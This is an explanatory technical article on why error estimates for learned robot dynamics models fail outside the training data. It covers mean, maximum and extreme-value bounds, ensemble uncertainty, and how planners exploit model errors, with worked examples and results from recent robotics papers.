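# Why estimated model error fails outside the training distribution: mean, maximum and extreme-value error bounds in learned control

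## Planning with a learned model, and what its error is

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to data, that takes a physical system's current state and a command and predicts the state a moment later. Roboticists use such models when they cannot write down the physics accurately enough, usually because of friction, slip or flexing parts. The robot can then plan by testing commands on the model before carrying any of them out. The model's predictions are always somewhat wrong, and whether a plan that looks safe in the model is also safe on the robot depends on how wrong they can be. This error is easy to measure, but only where data exist.

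### State, control and model error

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the *state* of a system as a minimal set of variables that, together with all control inputs from now on, determines everything the system will do next, regardless of how it reached that state. Which variables are needed depends on the task. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car in city traffic, while the tyres and suspension also matter for a racing car. The *control input* is whatever the controller sets, such as a force, a voltage or a steering command. The state x and the control input u are each lists of numbers, so a pair (x, u) is a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the two lists.

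The *true dynamics* f take a state and a control input to the next state, x′ = f(x, u). Here f is deterministic, so the same state and control always lead to the same next state. Nobody has a formula for f. An engineer can only evaluate it one point at a time, by bringing the robot into state x, applying u and recording what happens. The *learned model* g has the same inputs and outputs as f. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters until the average squared difference between its predictions and the recorded next states is small. The *model error* at a point is the size of the difference there:

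e(x, u) = ‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖

The double bars stand for Euclidean length. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) measures error this way. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) uses the continuous-time version, in which f and g return the state's rate of change instead of the next state.

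The error e is a function with a value at every state and control, and as Chou and colleagues point out, an engineer knows that value only at the data points. Statements such as "the model has an error of 0.01" therefore omit both the units and the states and controls where the error takes that value. Units matter because a state may mix metres with radians, and the size of the error then depends on how the state variables are scaled. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025), a study of flexible robot arms, divides each state variable by its standard deviation before computing errors, which is a sensible convention, though other scalings are possible.

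### Where the data come from

The basic method in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook is to run some controller on the robot, record the transitions (x, u, x′), fit g to them, and plan with g. The transitions used in the fit are the *training data*, and the *training distribution* is the distribution of their states and controls. Training reduces the error on these transitions, so measuring error on them makes the model look more accurate than it is. Engineers therefore usually measure error on *held-out data*, transitions from the same source that they keep out of training and use only for this purpose. The soft-arm study held out 17,451 transitions.

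Most statistical statements about held-out data also require *independent draws*, meaning that each sample comes from the same distribution and gives no information about the next. A recording of a single robot movement does not meet this requirement, because each state follows from the one before. A hundred readings taken a millisecond apart carry little more information than one. Knuth and colleagues accept training data from any source, including expert demonstrations, but they require independent draws for an additional set of samples, which they use to estimate how fast the error can change between points.

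A point that the training distribution rarely or never produces is *out of distribution*. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) uses the term for test conditions that differ from those in the training data. The soft arm is an example. A model trained on data without obstacles predicted that the arm would pass through a rigid sphere. No amount of held-out data from the obstacle-free setting could have exposed this error, because held-out data have the same gaps as the training data.

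Such gaps are normal because even a large dataset is sparse in a space with many dimensions. Knuth and colleagues trained one of their models on nine million samples of a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), with six state variables and six controls. They spread the samples evenly, and only over states near hover, with every angle within nine degrees of zero. Even so, a regular grid of nine million points in twelve dimensions would have fewer than four values along each axis.

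Data collectors cannot spread samples evenly on real hardware. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on learning reward functions for robots, describes their choice between random commands, which often leave the robot hovering around one place, and expert controllers, which produce trajectories that all look alike. The gaps are in the controls as much as in the states, so a familiar state with an unfamiliar command is also out of distribution. *OpenWAM* (2026), a framework for models that predict the outcomes of robot actions, notes that demonstrations cover only the combinations of action and outcome that the demonstrator chose.

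### Plans, feedback and the need for an upper bound

A *planner* is an algorithm that searches for a sequence of controls u₀, u₁, u₂, … which, according to the model, takes the system to a goal at low cost while avoiding obstacles. To evaluate a candidate sequence, the planner applies g to the starting state and the first control, then applies g to the predicted state and the next control, and so on to the end of the sequence. The planner of Knuth and colleagues grows a tree of predicted states, extending branches by sampling controls that lead towards unexplored states. *ATLAS* (Fang, Yao and Cheng, 2026) samples 300 candidate sequences, keeps the best 30, samples again around those, and repeats for 30 rounds. Its planner therefore evaluates about 9,000 sequences with the model without testing any on the real system, and it may well choose a sequence because the model's error makes it look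 better than it is. This is called *model exploitation*.

The robot can carry out the finished plan *open loop*, applying the stored controls without adjusting them. *TiPToP* (2026) presents a system that plans object manipulation for robot arms and executes its plans this way. The paper reports that open-loop execution suffices when the scene is static and the arm follows its path accurately, but fails when objects move or grasps slip. With *feedback*, the robot measures its state as it moves and adds a correction to the planned control based on how far it has strayed from the plan. Knuth and colleagues compared the two methods in a two-dimensional test system, using plans for 70 random pairs of start and goal. The largest deviation from the plan averaged 12.84 open loop and 0.099 with feedback.

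Model error still matters when the controller uses feedback, for two reasons. First, the standard correction relies on a linear approximation of the dynamics near the planned path. As the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, after a large disturbance the neglected terms may dominate, or the correction may demand more than the motors can deliver. Second, the controller usually computes its correction from the same learned model. When Knuth and colleagues applied feedback to quadrotor plans made without regard to where the model was reliable, the average largest deviation rose from 4.3 without feedback to 10.6 with it. Feedback corrects the effects of small model errors, so one still has to show that the errors are small wherever the robot goes.

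The error also has to be small without exception. If a plan passes 20 centimetres from a wall, a robot that typically strays by 5 centimetres will still collide if it once strays 25 centimetres towards the wall. The risk grows with the length of the plan. If the model error exceeds its assumed value at one step in a hundred, independently of the other steps, a plan of 50 steps has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one such excess. A safety argument therefore needs an upper bound ε such that e(x, u) ≤ ε at every state and control that may occur during execution. With this bound, one can calculate how far the robot may stray and keep obstacles outside a tube of that width around the plan. Chou and colleagues observe that the states that may occur depend in turn on the controller, because a poor one lets the robot wander over more of the state space, where it can meet larger errors.

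### How one-step errors accumulate

An error bound for a single step does not carry over unchanged to a plan of many steps. Let xₖ be the true state after k steps and x̂ₖ the state that the model predicts, with the same starting state and the same controls, applied open loop. Call the distance between them the gap, dₖ. At the next step the system moves to f(xₖ, uₖ), while the model, starting from a slightly wrong place, predicts g(x̂ₖ, uₖ). To compare the two, insert g(xₖ, uₖ), the prediction that the model would have made from the true state:

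dₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖g(x̂ₖ, uₖ) − g(xₖ, uₖ)‖ + ‖g(xₖ, uₖ) − f(xₖ, uₖ)‖ ≤ L·dₖ + ε

The second term is the fresh model error, at most ε. The first is the old gap after one pass through the model. The growth factor L is a *Lipschitz constant* of the model, a number such that the output changes by at most L times the change in the state. The gap starts at zero, so repeating the step k times gives

dₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

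for any L other than 1. When L is exactly 1 the sum is simply kε.

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the gap is at most 0.5 if L = 1. If L = 1.1, it can reach about 11.6, more than a thousand times the one-step error. If L = 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1, however long the plan. Good feedback can produce this last case, since a controller that shrinks every deviation by a tenth at each step gives the combined system L = 0.9.

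*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a more general version of the bound that also covers random dynamics. It shows that the bound is tight when the model is deterministic and linear, so the growth can happen. It also shows that the bound holds with the smaller of the model's and the true system's Lipschitz constants. The error may grow more slowly than the bound, because errors in different directions partly cancel and L measures sensitivity at the most sensitive place in a region, which the plan may never visit.

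The bound's weaker point is its assumption about ε. Asadi and colleagues require the one-step bound to hold at every state and every action. Fang and colleagues, who prove the deterministic version for a model that predicts compressed camera images, require it only along the true trajectories of the candidate plans. This is much less demanding, but the engineer does not know those trajectories in advance. Suppose that ε = 0.01 is correct near the data and L = 1.1. After 20 steps the gap may already be 0.57, and the real system may have drifted to states where the one-step error exceeds 0.01. The assumption then fails, and the real gap can grow larger than the formula's bound.

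### A one-dimensional example

A system with a single state variable and no control shows the same thing in a form that anyone can check by hand:

- true dynamics: x′ = x + 0.1 sin x
- learned model: x′ = 1.1x
- data: states drawn independently and uniformly from the interval [−1, 1]

The model error at x is 0.1·|x − sin x|. The learned model is reasonable because sin x is close to x for small x, and a least-squares fit of a straight line through the origin to such data would have a slope of about 1.09. Both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1.1, the growth factor from the calculation above. Outside the interval, where there are no data, the sine bends away from the straight line. The example is useful because the true error is known everywhere, so one can compare it with any bound derived from the data alone.

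Engineers use three kinds of number for that purpose. The *average error* is the mean of e over held-out data and describes typical performance. The *largest observed error* is the maximum of e over the same data, but errors at unseen points can exceed it. The *estimated worst case* uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate a maximum that no sample has reached from the largest values in many batches of samples. Before a planner can rely on any of these numbers, engineers must establish the region of states and controls over which the bound holds and the probability that it holds there.

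## Mean and maximum error on held-out data

The mean and maximum error on held-out data are exact for the points tested. They also support conclusions about the error at untested points, provided those points come from the same distribution as the data.

### What an average error guarantees

The average bounds no single error. Take one model with an error of 0.004 everywhere, and another with no error at 99 points in 100 and an error of 0.4 at the last. They have the same average, but only the second could surprise a robot badly. What the average does limit is how often large errors occur, because large errors raise it. *Markov's inequality* gives the exact limit. Let μ be the true mean error over the distribution of the data and t any threshold. Errors of t or more contribute at least t times their probability to the mean, and no error is negative, so

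P(e ≥ t) ≤ μ/t

When the mean error is 0.004, at most one draw in ten has an error of 0.04 or more, and at most one in a hundred has an error of 0.4 or more. The second model reaches this last limit exactly, so tightening the inequality requires knowing more about the errors.

This is weak support for a plan, because the error may exceed even a hundred times the average at one step in a hundred, which is too often for a plan of 50 steps. The inequality also needs the true mean, which the held-out average only estimates. A sample of 100 held-out points would include none of the second model's bad points 37 per cent of the time, and the engineer would then report an average error of zero.

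### What the largest of N errors guarantees

The maximum supports a stronger statement. Let M be the largest of N independent held-out errors. Pick a small probability α, and let t be the level that the error at a fresh draw exceeds with probability α. (Such a level exists if the errors are continuously distributed. If they are not, the result below still holds, with some slack.) Fresh draws exceed M with probability greater than α only if M lies below t, and M lies below t only if all N held-out errors do. Each of them does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of such an unlucky held-out set is (1 − α)ᴺ. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for α gives

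α = 1 − δ^(1/N)

With confidence 1 − δ, the error on a new draw from the same distribution exceeds M, the largest error among the N held-out points, with probability at most α. At 95 per cent confidence, α is roughly 3/N, which gives 1 per cent for 299 points and about 0.3 per cent for 1,000. Here δ is the risk that the held-out set missed the large errors, and α limits the share of future draws whose error exceeds M.

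The guarantee holds for any true dynamics, any learned model and any number of dimensions. But it does not limit how far an error can exceed M. It also fails for the maximum error on the training data, because training has reduced those errors.

Independence is the condition most often violated in robot data. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tests a published dynamics model of a four-legged robot on 10,000 recorded time steps, and counts only 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps among them. If all 10,000 steps were independent, the formula would give α = 0.03 per cent per step. The safer calculation uses the largest error in each trajectory and sets N to 20. It guarantees that the probability of a new trajectory containing an error above M is at most 14 per cent.

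### Different points, and more of them

The formula describes a single new point drawn from the data distribution. A plan contains many points, and they come from a different distribution.

Let p be the density of the data, q the density of the points that plans visit, and A the set of points where the error exceeds M. Under p, the probability of A is at most α. Under q it is

∫_A q = ∫_A (q/p)·p ≤ r·α

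where r is the largest value of the ratio q/p. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the data are uniform on [−1, 1], with density 0.5. Suppose that plans visit only the outer states, those between 0.9 and 1 in absolute value, and visit them evenly. Their density there is 5, so r = 10, and an exceedance probability of 0.3 per cent can become 3 per cent. In this case it does become 3 per cent, because the model's largest errors lie at the ends of the interval.

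The factor r can be much larger than ten. In the twelve-dimensional quadrotor data of Knuth and colleagues, a plan that used only half the range of each variable would have r = 2¹², or 4,096. The limit r·α would then be above 1 and therefore useless, even though every point of the plan lies inside the region that the data cover. Getting back to 0.3 per cent would take about four million held-out points. Where p is zero but q is not, r is infinite and no number of points is enough. Engineers also seldom know q, because it depends on the planner, which uses the learned model to select its points.

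The number of points matters even if q and p are identical. In the worst case the guarantee allows, each point has a 0.3 per cent chance of exceeding M. The chance that none of 1,000 independent points does so is then 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, which leaves a 95 per cent chance of at least one violation. Averaged over possible held-out sets, the probability is one half, because the largest of 1,000 held-out errors and 1,000 new ones is equally likely to be in either group. Even that is too high for a safety argument. To keep the risk of any violation among 1,000 points below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer needs about 300,000 independent held-out points. Successive states in a plan are not independent, so violations may cluster, which may lower the chance of having at least one, but an engineer cannot count on this.

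### The example at x = 3

The model error in the example is 0.1·|x − sin x|. On [−1, 1] its mean is 0.0040 and its maximum is 0.0159, at the ends of the interval. The largest error in a thousand held-out draws will almost always be within one per cent of that maximum. At x = 3 the error is 0.286, which is 18 times the maximum on [−1, 1] and 71 times the mean.

More data from [−1, 1] would estimate the value 0.0159 more precisely but would not reveal the error at x = 3, because none of the draws would land there. Suppose a second system follows the same curve as the first inside the interval and runs parallel to the learned model outside it, so its error at x = 3 is 0.0159. Both systems produce the same data, so no calculation from the data alone can distinguish an error of 0.0159 at x = 3 from one of 0.286. An engineer has to add an assumption about how the error behaves between the data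 and x = 3.

The real system does leave the interval. Started at x = 1, it moves to 1.084 in one step and passes 3 after 32 steps. With ε = 0.0159 and L = 1.1, the formula for accumulated error gives a bound of 0.033 on the gap between prediction and reality after two steps, but the actual gap is already 0.037. After twelve steps the bound is 0.34, but the model predicts 3.14 while the system has reached only 2.13, a gap of 1.0. The formula is correct, but its input ε stopped being an upper bound as soon as the system left the interval.

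### Ensembles and networks that predict their own error

Engineers often replace the single number with an error estimate that varies from point to point. In the best-known method, *ensemble disagreement*, they train several models on the same kind of data, each from different random starting parameters, and use the spread of the models' predictions at a point to estimate the error there. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the intended behavior, in which the models converge to identical predictions where there are data and disagree elsewhere. Another method gives the network an extra output trained to predict the size of its own error.

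Both estimates have a value at x = 3, but that value is extrapolated from the data. Training makes the members of an ensemble agree on the data, and nothing in ordinary training makes them disagree elsewhere. In the example, suppose each member is a straight line through the origin, fitted to its own 1,000 draws. The slopes are near 1.09 and typically differ by about 0.0002, so at x = 3 the members agree to within roughly 0.0005, while each is wrong by about 0.26. More flexible members would differ more at x = 3, by an amount that depends on their architecture and starting parameters, because the data contain no information about the sine curve there. Flexibility does not guarantee different predictions, though. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that members with independent starting parameters converged to very similar predictions.

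Predicted errors have the same defect. The formula 0.016·|x|³ matches the example's true error to within 0.0002 everywhere on [−1, 1], and a predictor that returns the error of the nearest data point matches the true error about as well. At x = 3 the formula predicts 0.43, which is too large, and the nearest-point predictor gives 0.0159, which is far too small. Held-out data from the interval give no reason to prefer the formula.

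Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested ensemble disagreement on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block across a table. Their three models predict compressed image features, and a separate readout converts these features into block positions, which let the researchers compare disagreement with error in physical units. For one-step predictions on familiar data, disagreement ranked the errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 is a perfect ordering, 0 is none). With actions unlike those in training, the error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large as with familiar actions, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large.

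They also ran 200 trials in which the floor became slippery partway through. The error rose to 2.79 times its value in the same trials without the change, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of normal trials went off in 2 per cent of the slippery ones. A change of lighting, which has no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement to 1.13 times, more than any of the physical changes did. Khan and Šiljak trace the failure to the training data, which contain a single value of friction. In the terms used above, p is zero at every other value of friction. The models could fit the data without learning how the block's past motion reveals the friction, so they all ignored it in the same way.

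The three models were trained for only about 5 per cent as many steps as the published model they replicate, and the test covers a single task. Better-trained models could give different alarm rates. The explanation seems more likely to hold, because the published model did not account for the block's motion either.

The clearest recent test of networks that predict their own error comes from chemistry. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained networks to predict both the energy of a molecule and the variance of their own error, and combined ten such networks into an ensemble. Their total uncertainty adds the average predicted variance to the disagreement between members. They trained on the lower-energy half of each molecule's configurations and tested on configurations above the 55th percentile, using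 five splits of the data. They then measured the mismatch between the predicted variance and the actual squared error. This mismatch was about four times as large outside the training range as inside it for networks trained only on high-accuracy energies, and about seven times as large for networks first trained on less accurate ones. The networks were underestimating their errors, and a correction fitted inside the range did not solve the problem.

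Tolloso and colleagues suggest a plausible mechanism. The variance output learns from errors on the training configurations, which keep shrinking during training, and then predicts similarly small values for configurations where the errors have not shrunk. The problem can occur even on new data from a familiar source. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) found that a confidence output optimal on its training scenes was still overconfident on held-out scenes.

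These estimates can still help rank errors. In the chemistry test, the networks ranked errors outside the training range better than those inside it, so their estimates could identify risky configurations but not how large the errors would be. Singh found the same in the model of the four-legged robot. Over 100 predicted steps, ensemble disagreement ranked the errors with a correlation of 0.90. At a single step, however, the disagreement was 8.3 times smaller than the error, and only 16 per cent of errors fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated normal distribution. This is partly because the ensemble's members share most of their parameters. Singh's independently trained members did better, but their errors were still larger than their spread implied.

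Ranking inputs by estimated error is enough to decide where to collect more data, but a collision check needs the error as a distance. Engineers can rescale the spread of predictions using held-out data, as conformal prediction does more formally, but the resulting scale is calibrated only for data from the same source.

Disagreement can fail even to rank errors. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured the correlation between disagreement and error for five models of a simulated running robot. It was 0.678 under actions like those of a trained controller and 0.027 under random actions. In two other families of models, disagreement still ranked errors usefully across a range of familiar and unfamiliar situations, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417, so the result depends on the model.

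Some learned error estimates do grow where the error grows. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained 40 small networks on a formula from fluid dynamics, first on the full range of inputs and then with part of the range withheld. Withholding that part raised the ensemble's error over the full range from 0.00046 to 0.038. The networks also disagreed more in the withheld part, but not by enough, so the ensemble was overconfident there. *Active operator learning with predictive uncertainty quantification for partial differential equations* (2025) reports a better result. The predicted uncertainty increased along with the error when inputs had finer spatial detail than any in training. Fine detail is visible in the input, and a network can learn from its training data that finer detail means larger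 errors. The pushing models could not learn a similar relation for friction. An engineer rarely knows beforehand how a robot's new inputs will differ from the training data, so an estimate that worked for one kind of difference gives no upper bound on the error for another.

### One maximum for every place

A single maximum can also be too large, even if it is valid throughout a region. The worst point in the region determines M, so a planner that uses M everywhere assumes the same error where the model is most accurate. In the example, the error at x = 0.5 is 0.0021, about an eighth of the maximum. A system that stays within 0.5 of zero would keep about eight times as far from obstacles as it needs to. On a real task, this can rule out every plan. When Chou and colleagues used the maximum training error as a uniform bound, they found no plan for any of their 65 quadrotor problems.

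Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty in *From Points to Sets* with a simulated drone that carries a hanging load through a gate. They took the worst-case error of their learned model to be the largest value over 547 validation steps, which was 2.46. Even if those steps were independent, about 0.5 per cent of new draws could exceed that value. Yet it was already too large to be useful, because it made the safety margin negative for all three constraints, so their formal guarantee did not apply to the physical drone. They attribute the gap mainly to extreme swings of the load, near the edge of the training data, but the same error bound of 2.46 applies in gentle flight as well.

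In their experiment, the margin needed for a different source of error, uncertainty about the drone's current state, differed by up to a factor of twelve between constraints. The drone and its load cleared the gate in two of five flights with one fixed margin, and in all five with margins recomputed for each constraint at each time step.

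## How planners seek out the places where the model is wrong

A planner chooses plans by their predicted outcomes, so it favours plans that look better than they are because of the model's error. The same statistical effect appears whenever someone picks the best of many uncertain estimates. It is older than the phrase "model exploitation", which became standard only after 2018, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026).

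### The best of 1,000 plans

Suppose that a planner compares plans by cost, where lower is better, and that for each plan

predicted cost = true cost − optimism

A plan's optimism is its true cost minus the cost the model predicts. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans with the same true cost, whose optimism values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The model is unbiased, and a test on randomly picked plans would confirm that. But the planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which here is the one with the largest optimism. The largest of 1,000 such draws is 3.24σ on average, so the chosen plan looks, on average, that much better than it is. Fewer than one plan in 1,500 has an optimism that large, so a held-out test of 100 plans would probably include none.

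The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.5σ for 100 to 3.9σ for 10,000. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates it as σ√(2 ln N) for N candidates, which is somewhat too high at these sizes. The result assumes that the errors are independent of the true costs and that the set of candidates is fixed, whereas most planners sample new candidates around the best earlier ones. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, notes without assuming a normal distribution that even a model that is unbiased at every candidate overestimates the one the planner selects.

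Selection also weakens the guarantee based on M, the largest held-out error. If each of N candidates contains an error above M with probability α, the chosen plan contains one with probability up to N·α, because the planner may choose whichever candidate has the error. The density ratio r from the previous section can therefore be as large as N. With α = 0.3 per cent and 1,000 candidates, N·α is 3, which is above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing even though every candidate came from the data distribution.

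Search can still help despite these errors. Suppose that the true costs also vary, independently of the errors and with the same standard deviation σ. Among 1,000 plans, the one with the lowest predicted cost then looks 4.6σ better than an average plan, and half of that advantage is real. In this setting, a larger search always improves the expected true cost of the chosen plan, even though the prediction becomes more optimistic.

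A larger search can do harm when the errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose 99 per cent of the candidates are familiar and equally good, with errors of standard deviation σ. The other 1 per cent are unlike the data, with errors of standard deviation 5σ and a true cost that is higher by 3σ. The planner picks one of these worse plans about 14 per cent of the time with 100 candidates, about 67 per cent with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000. The root-mean-square error over all candidates is only 1.1σ, so an average would hardly reveal the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the related result that a model with low prediction error can still rank a worse policy above a better one.

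Jia and colleagues devised a test to tell these situations apart. They used *world models*, here learned dynamics models that predict compressed camera images, on tasks with a known solution. When the planner failed, they compared the model's predicted cost for the known solution with its predicted costs for the candidates the planner had tried. If the solution had the lowest predicted cost, the model had ranked it correctly but the planner had never tried it, so they counted a search failure. Otherwise the model had ranked some candidate at least as high as the solution, so they counted a scoring failure.

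On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, 29 of 34 failures with one model and 23 of 28 with another were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had a lower cost than the plan the search found. The cost function was sound there, because it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 when computed on the images the robot actually reached, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.54 when computed on the predicted images. Making the search four times as large lowered the true cost only where search failures were the main problem, and the improvement was clear for only one model.

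### Planning by gradient

A neural network is differentiable, so a planner can compute how the predicted cost changes with each control and adjust all the controls downhill. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, split this direction of travel into two parts:

−∇(predicted cost) = −∇(true cost) + ∇(optimism)

Each step of the planner's search moves partly towards a better plan and partly towards one whose value the model overestimates more. Even a small error can have a steep slope. For a control u, an error of 0.01·sin(1000u) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Ordinary training fits predicted values to recorded ones and does nothing to make the slopes accurate. Once the planner has made the easy improvements, most of the remaining slope may come from the error, and the planner follows it to controls that the data did not cover.

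Liu and colleagues observed this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. From each of 720 states, they executed the gradient planner's plans after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps of optimisation. They measured the robot's final distance from its current subgoal as the squared distance between compressed images. This distance was 25.3 without optimisation, 23.0 after 10 steps, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

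They also kept the model and the states fixed and changed only the source of the plans. Over 300 states, optimism averaged 1.9 for control sequences recorded in the training data and 17.4 for sequences found by gradient search. The rank correlation between predicted and actual distances was 0.41 for the recorded sequences but −0.03 for the search results, where the predictions no longer distinguished good plans from bad ones. Testing the model only on recorded controls would have underestimated the optimism of the planner's own plans by a factor of about nine.

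A model's error depends on which planner uses it, so *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts exploitation of the model as a planner error when another planner could have avoided it with the same model.

Unfamiliar inputs may be only part of the explanation. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried two repairs in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. First, they ran the gradient planner's control sequences in a simulator and retrained the model on the resulting trajectories. With replanning, success stayed at 76 per cent on block pushing and 80 per cent on a navigation task with a wall, and rose from 68 to 88 per cent in a maze. The second repair, *adversarial training*, computes the small change in state and controls that most increases the prediction error for each recorded transition, and trains the model to predict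 the recorded next state despite that change. Success rose to 92, 96 and 98 per cent on the same three tasks.

In the first version of their paper, from December 2025, Parthasarathy and colleagues presented both methods as ways to close the gap between the model and the simulator. In the current version, they conclude that adding the planner's trajectories does not close the gap and that the planner needs a smoother cost surface. Adversarial training smooths the surface by making the model's predictions change less around the recorded data, but it adds no information about the true system. It can therefore remove misleading slopes near that data but cannot correct predictions far from it. They also found that overly large perturbations in adversarial training can make planning worse.

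It is harder to establish whether extra optimisation loses tasks that a shorter search would have solved. *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) tested this with a small network that improves plans using the model's gradients. Chen took eight block-pushing scenes and two related world models, replayed the same first ten commands in each of the 16 combinations, and gave the next planning decision 4, 8 or 12 updates. All later decisions got 8. The robot succeeded in 9 of the 16 cases with 4 updates, 8 cases with 8 updates and 7 cases with 12 updates. No case that failed with fewer updates succeeded with more.

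Both successes that became failures were in the same scene, where the predicted cost fell from 19.7 to 10.3 with one model and from 21.7 to 7.5 with the other. That pattern fits the planner exploiting model error, but Chen does not identify the cause, and one scene in eight is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Long plans and trained planners

The one-dimensional example shows why long plans are more exposed to model error. Suppose a robot at x = 1 has to reach x = 3 quickly, and it can either drift there or use a motor. The model correctly predicts that the motor takes 20 steps, but it predicts that drifting takes 12 steps when it really takes 32, so the planner chooses to drift. Almost all of the false advantage comes from states above 1, where there are no data, and only a plan of many steps gets far into them.

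Jia and colleagues found a similar effect in block pushing. When they doubled the distance to the goal, half of one model's failures became scoring failures. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes a bound on how much a model can overestimate a plan's return (its total reward). The bound depends on the number of steps and the worst model error in the region where the planner uses the model.

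The planner can also be a neural network that learns to lower the predicted cost inside a fixed world model. Training then repeats the selection over many tasks, so a single flaw in the model can affect a whole class of plans. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained such a planner for a simulated arm that moves a cube. In some of its failures, the grasp missed the cube, but the model had predicted that the cube would stick to the arm. They point out that no improvement in search can fix this error.

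Sommer and Schilling ran the trained planner, added its trajectories to the model's data, and retrained the model and then the planner. On a scale where 0 is the success rate of an arm that does nothing and 100 is success on every task, one round raised the score from 83.4 to 88.6. With another world model, two rounds raised it from 66.6 to 84.8. Missed grasps became much less common with the first model, but the planner still exploited some of the model's errors, and Sommer and Schilling could not say when this would recur.

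### Cases with little sign of exploitation

Gradients do not always make exploitation worse. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested a planner that repeatedly replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current plan and solves the simpler problem. Its main version starts from a plan found by sampling. A simulated robot had to reach goals among hazards, with a model learned entirely from logged data. Younger compared the main version with two pure sampling planners that drew 128 times as many sequences, and measured optimism as the predicted return minus the return the robot received.

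Every planner was optimistic, on average by 2.05 to 2.19 for plans of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 for plans of 30. The combined planner's average was within the range of the pure samplers' averages at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30, which is well within the uncertainty. Younger found no evidence that the combined planner exploited the model more than the pure samplers did.

This is good evidence that gradient steps need not add to the optimism that sampling produces. It does not rule out that all the planners exploit the model's errors, because the comparison includes no plans made without search. Younger attributes the optimism they share to the part of the model that estimates returns beyond the end of the plan, which was deliberately trained to fit better-than-average outcomes. An error that raises every plan's score equally does not affect which plan the planner chooses.

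The safety results also suggest that the planners were not exploiting the model's errors. Across the planners tested, 93 to 98 per cent of violations followed a plan that the model had marked as too close to a hazard. If the planners had been exploiting the model's errors about safety, most violations would have followed plans that it had marked as safe.

One likely reason the result differs from the maze experiment is that Younger's planner is more restricted in how far it can search. It pays a penalty for moving far from its previous plan in one iteration and rejects steps for which the linear approximation was poor. In the maze, the gradient planner started from random controls and ran for up to 90 steps, although the first ten produced nearly all the real improvement. Younger also limited how steeply some of the models could change, but the 10-step comparison pools these with models that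 had no such limit, so it does not show whether the limit mattered.

Short plans help too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns for a simulated two-link pendulum. It suggests that this is because the horizon (the number of steps planned ahead) is short and the planner replans at every step. In Younger's results, optimism grew with the horizon, but each horizon had its own model, so the effect of the horizon can't be separated from the effect of the model.

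The amount of data also matters, and Younger had about a million transitions for a robot with only two controls. But these papers differ in many ways at once. Jia and colleagues provide firmer evidence because they changed only the numerical precision of their block-pushing models, and when they reduced it, most failures became scoring failures.

A safety margin can compensate for some overestimation of the distance to a hazard. On Younger's easier task, the combined planner's violation rate fell from 57 per cent of episodes without a margin to 7 per cent with a margin of half a metre. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, it fell from 37 to 13 per cent with margins of 10 and 20 centimetres, then rose to 43 per cent at half a metre, where the planner more often failed to find a plan that kept the required distance.

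Leaving the training data does not by itself make a plan worse. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied planners that score plans with a reward function learned from human preferences. Harder search lowered the true return on every task except opening a window, where most states lay outside the labelled data even without search. On that task, random changes to the starting plan lowered the return by only 0.33 standard deviations, and choosing among the changed plans raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. On the other tasks, the changes lowered the return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and choosing among the changed plans recovered only part of the loss.

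### Collecting data where the planner goes

*SAFER* shows that if the search finds the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, that plan's true cost exceeds the best candidate's by at most the sum of the model's errors on those two plans. Errors on other candidates don't affect this bound. Retraining on data from the chosen plans helps because it reduces one of the two errors, the one on the chosen plan.

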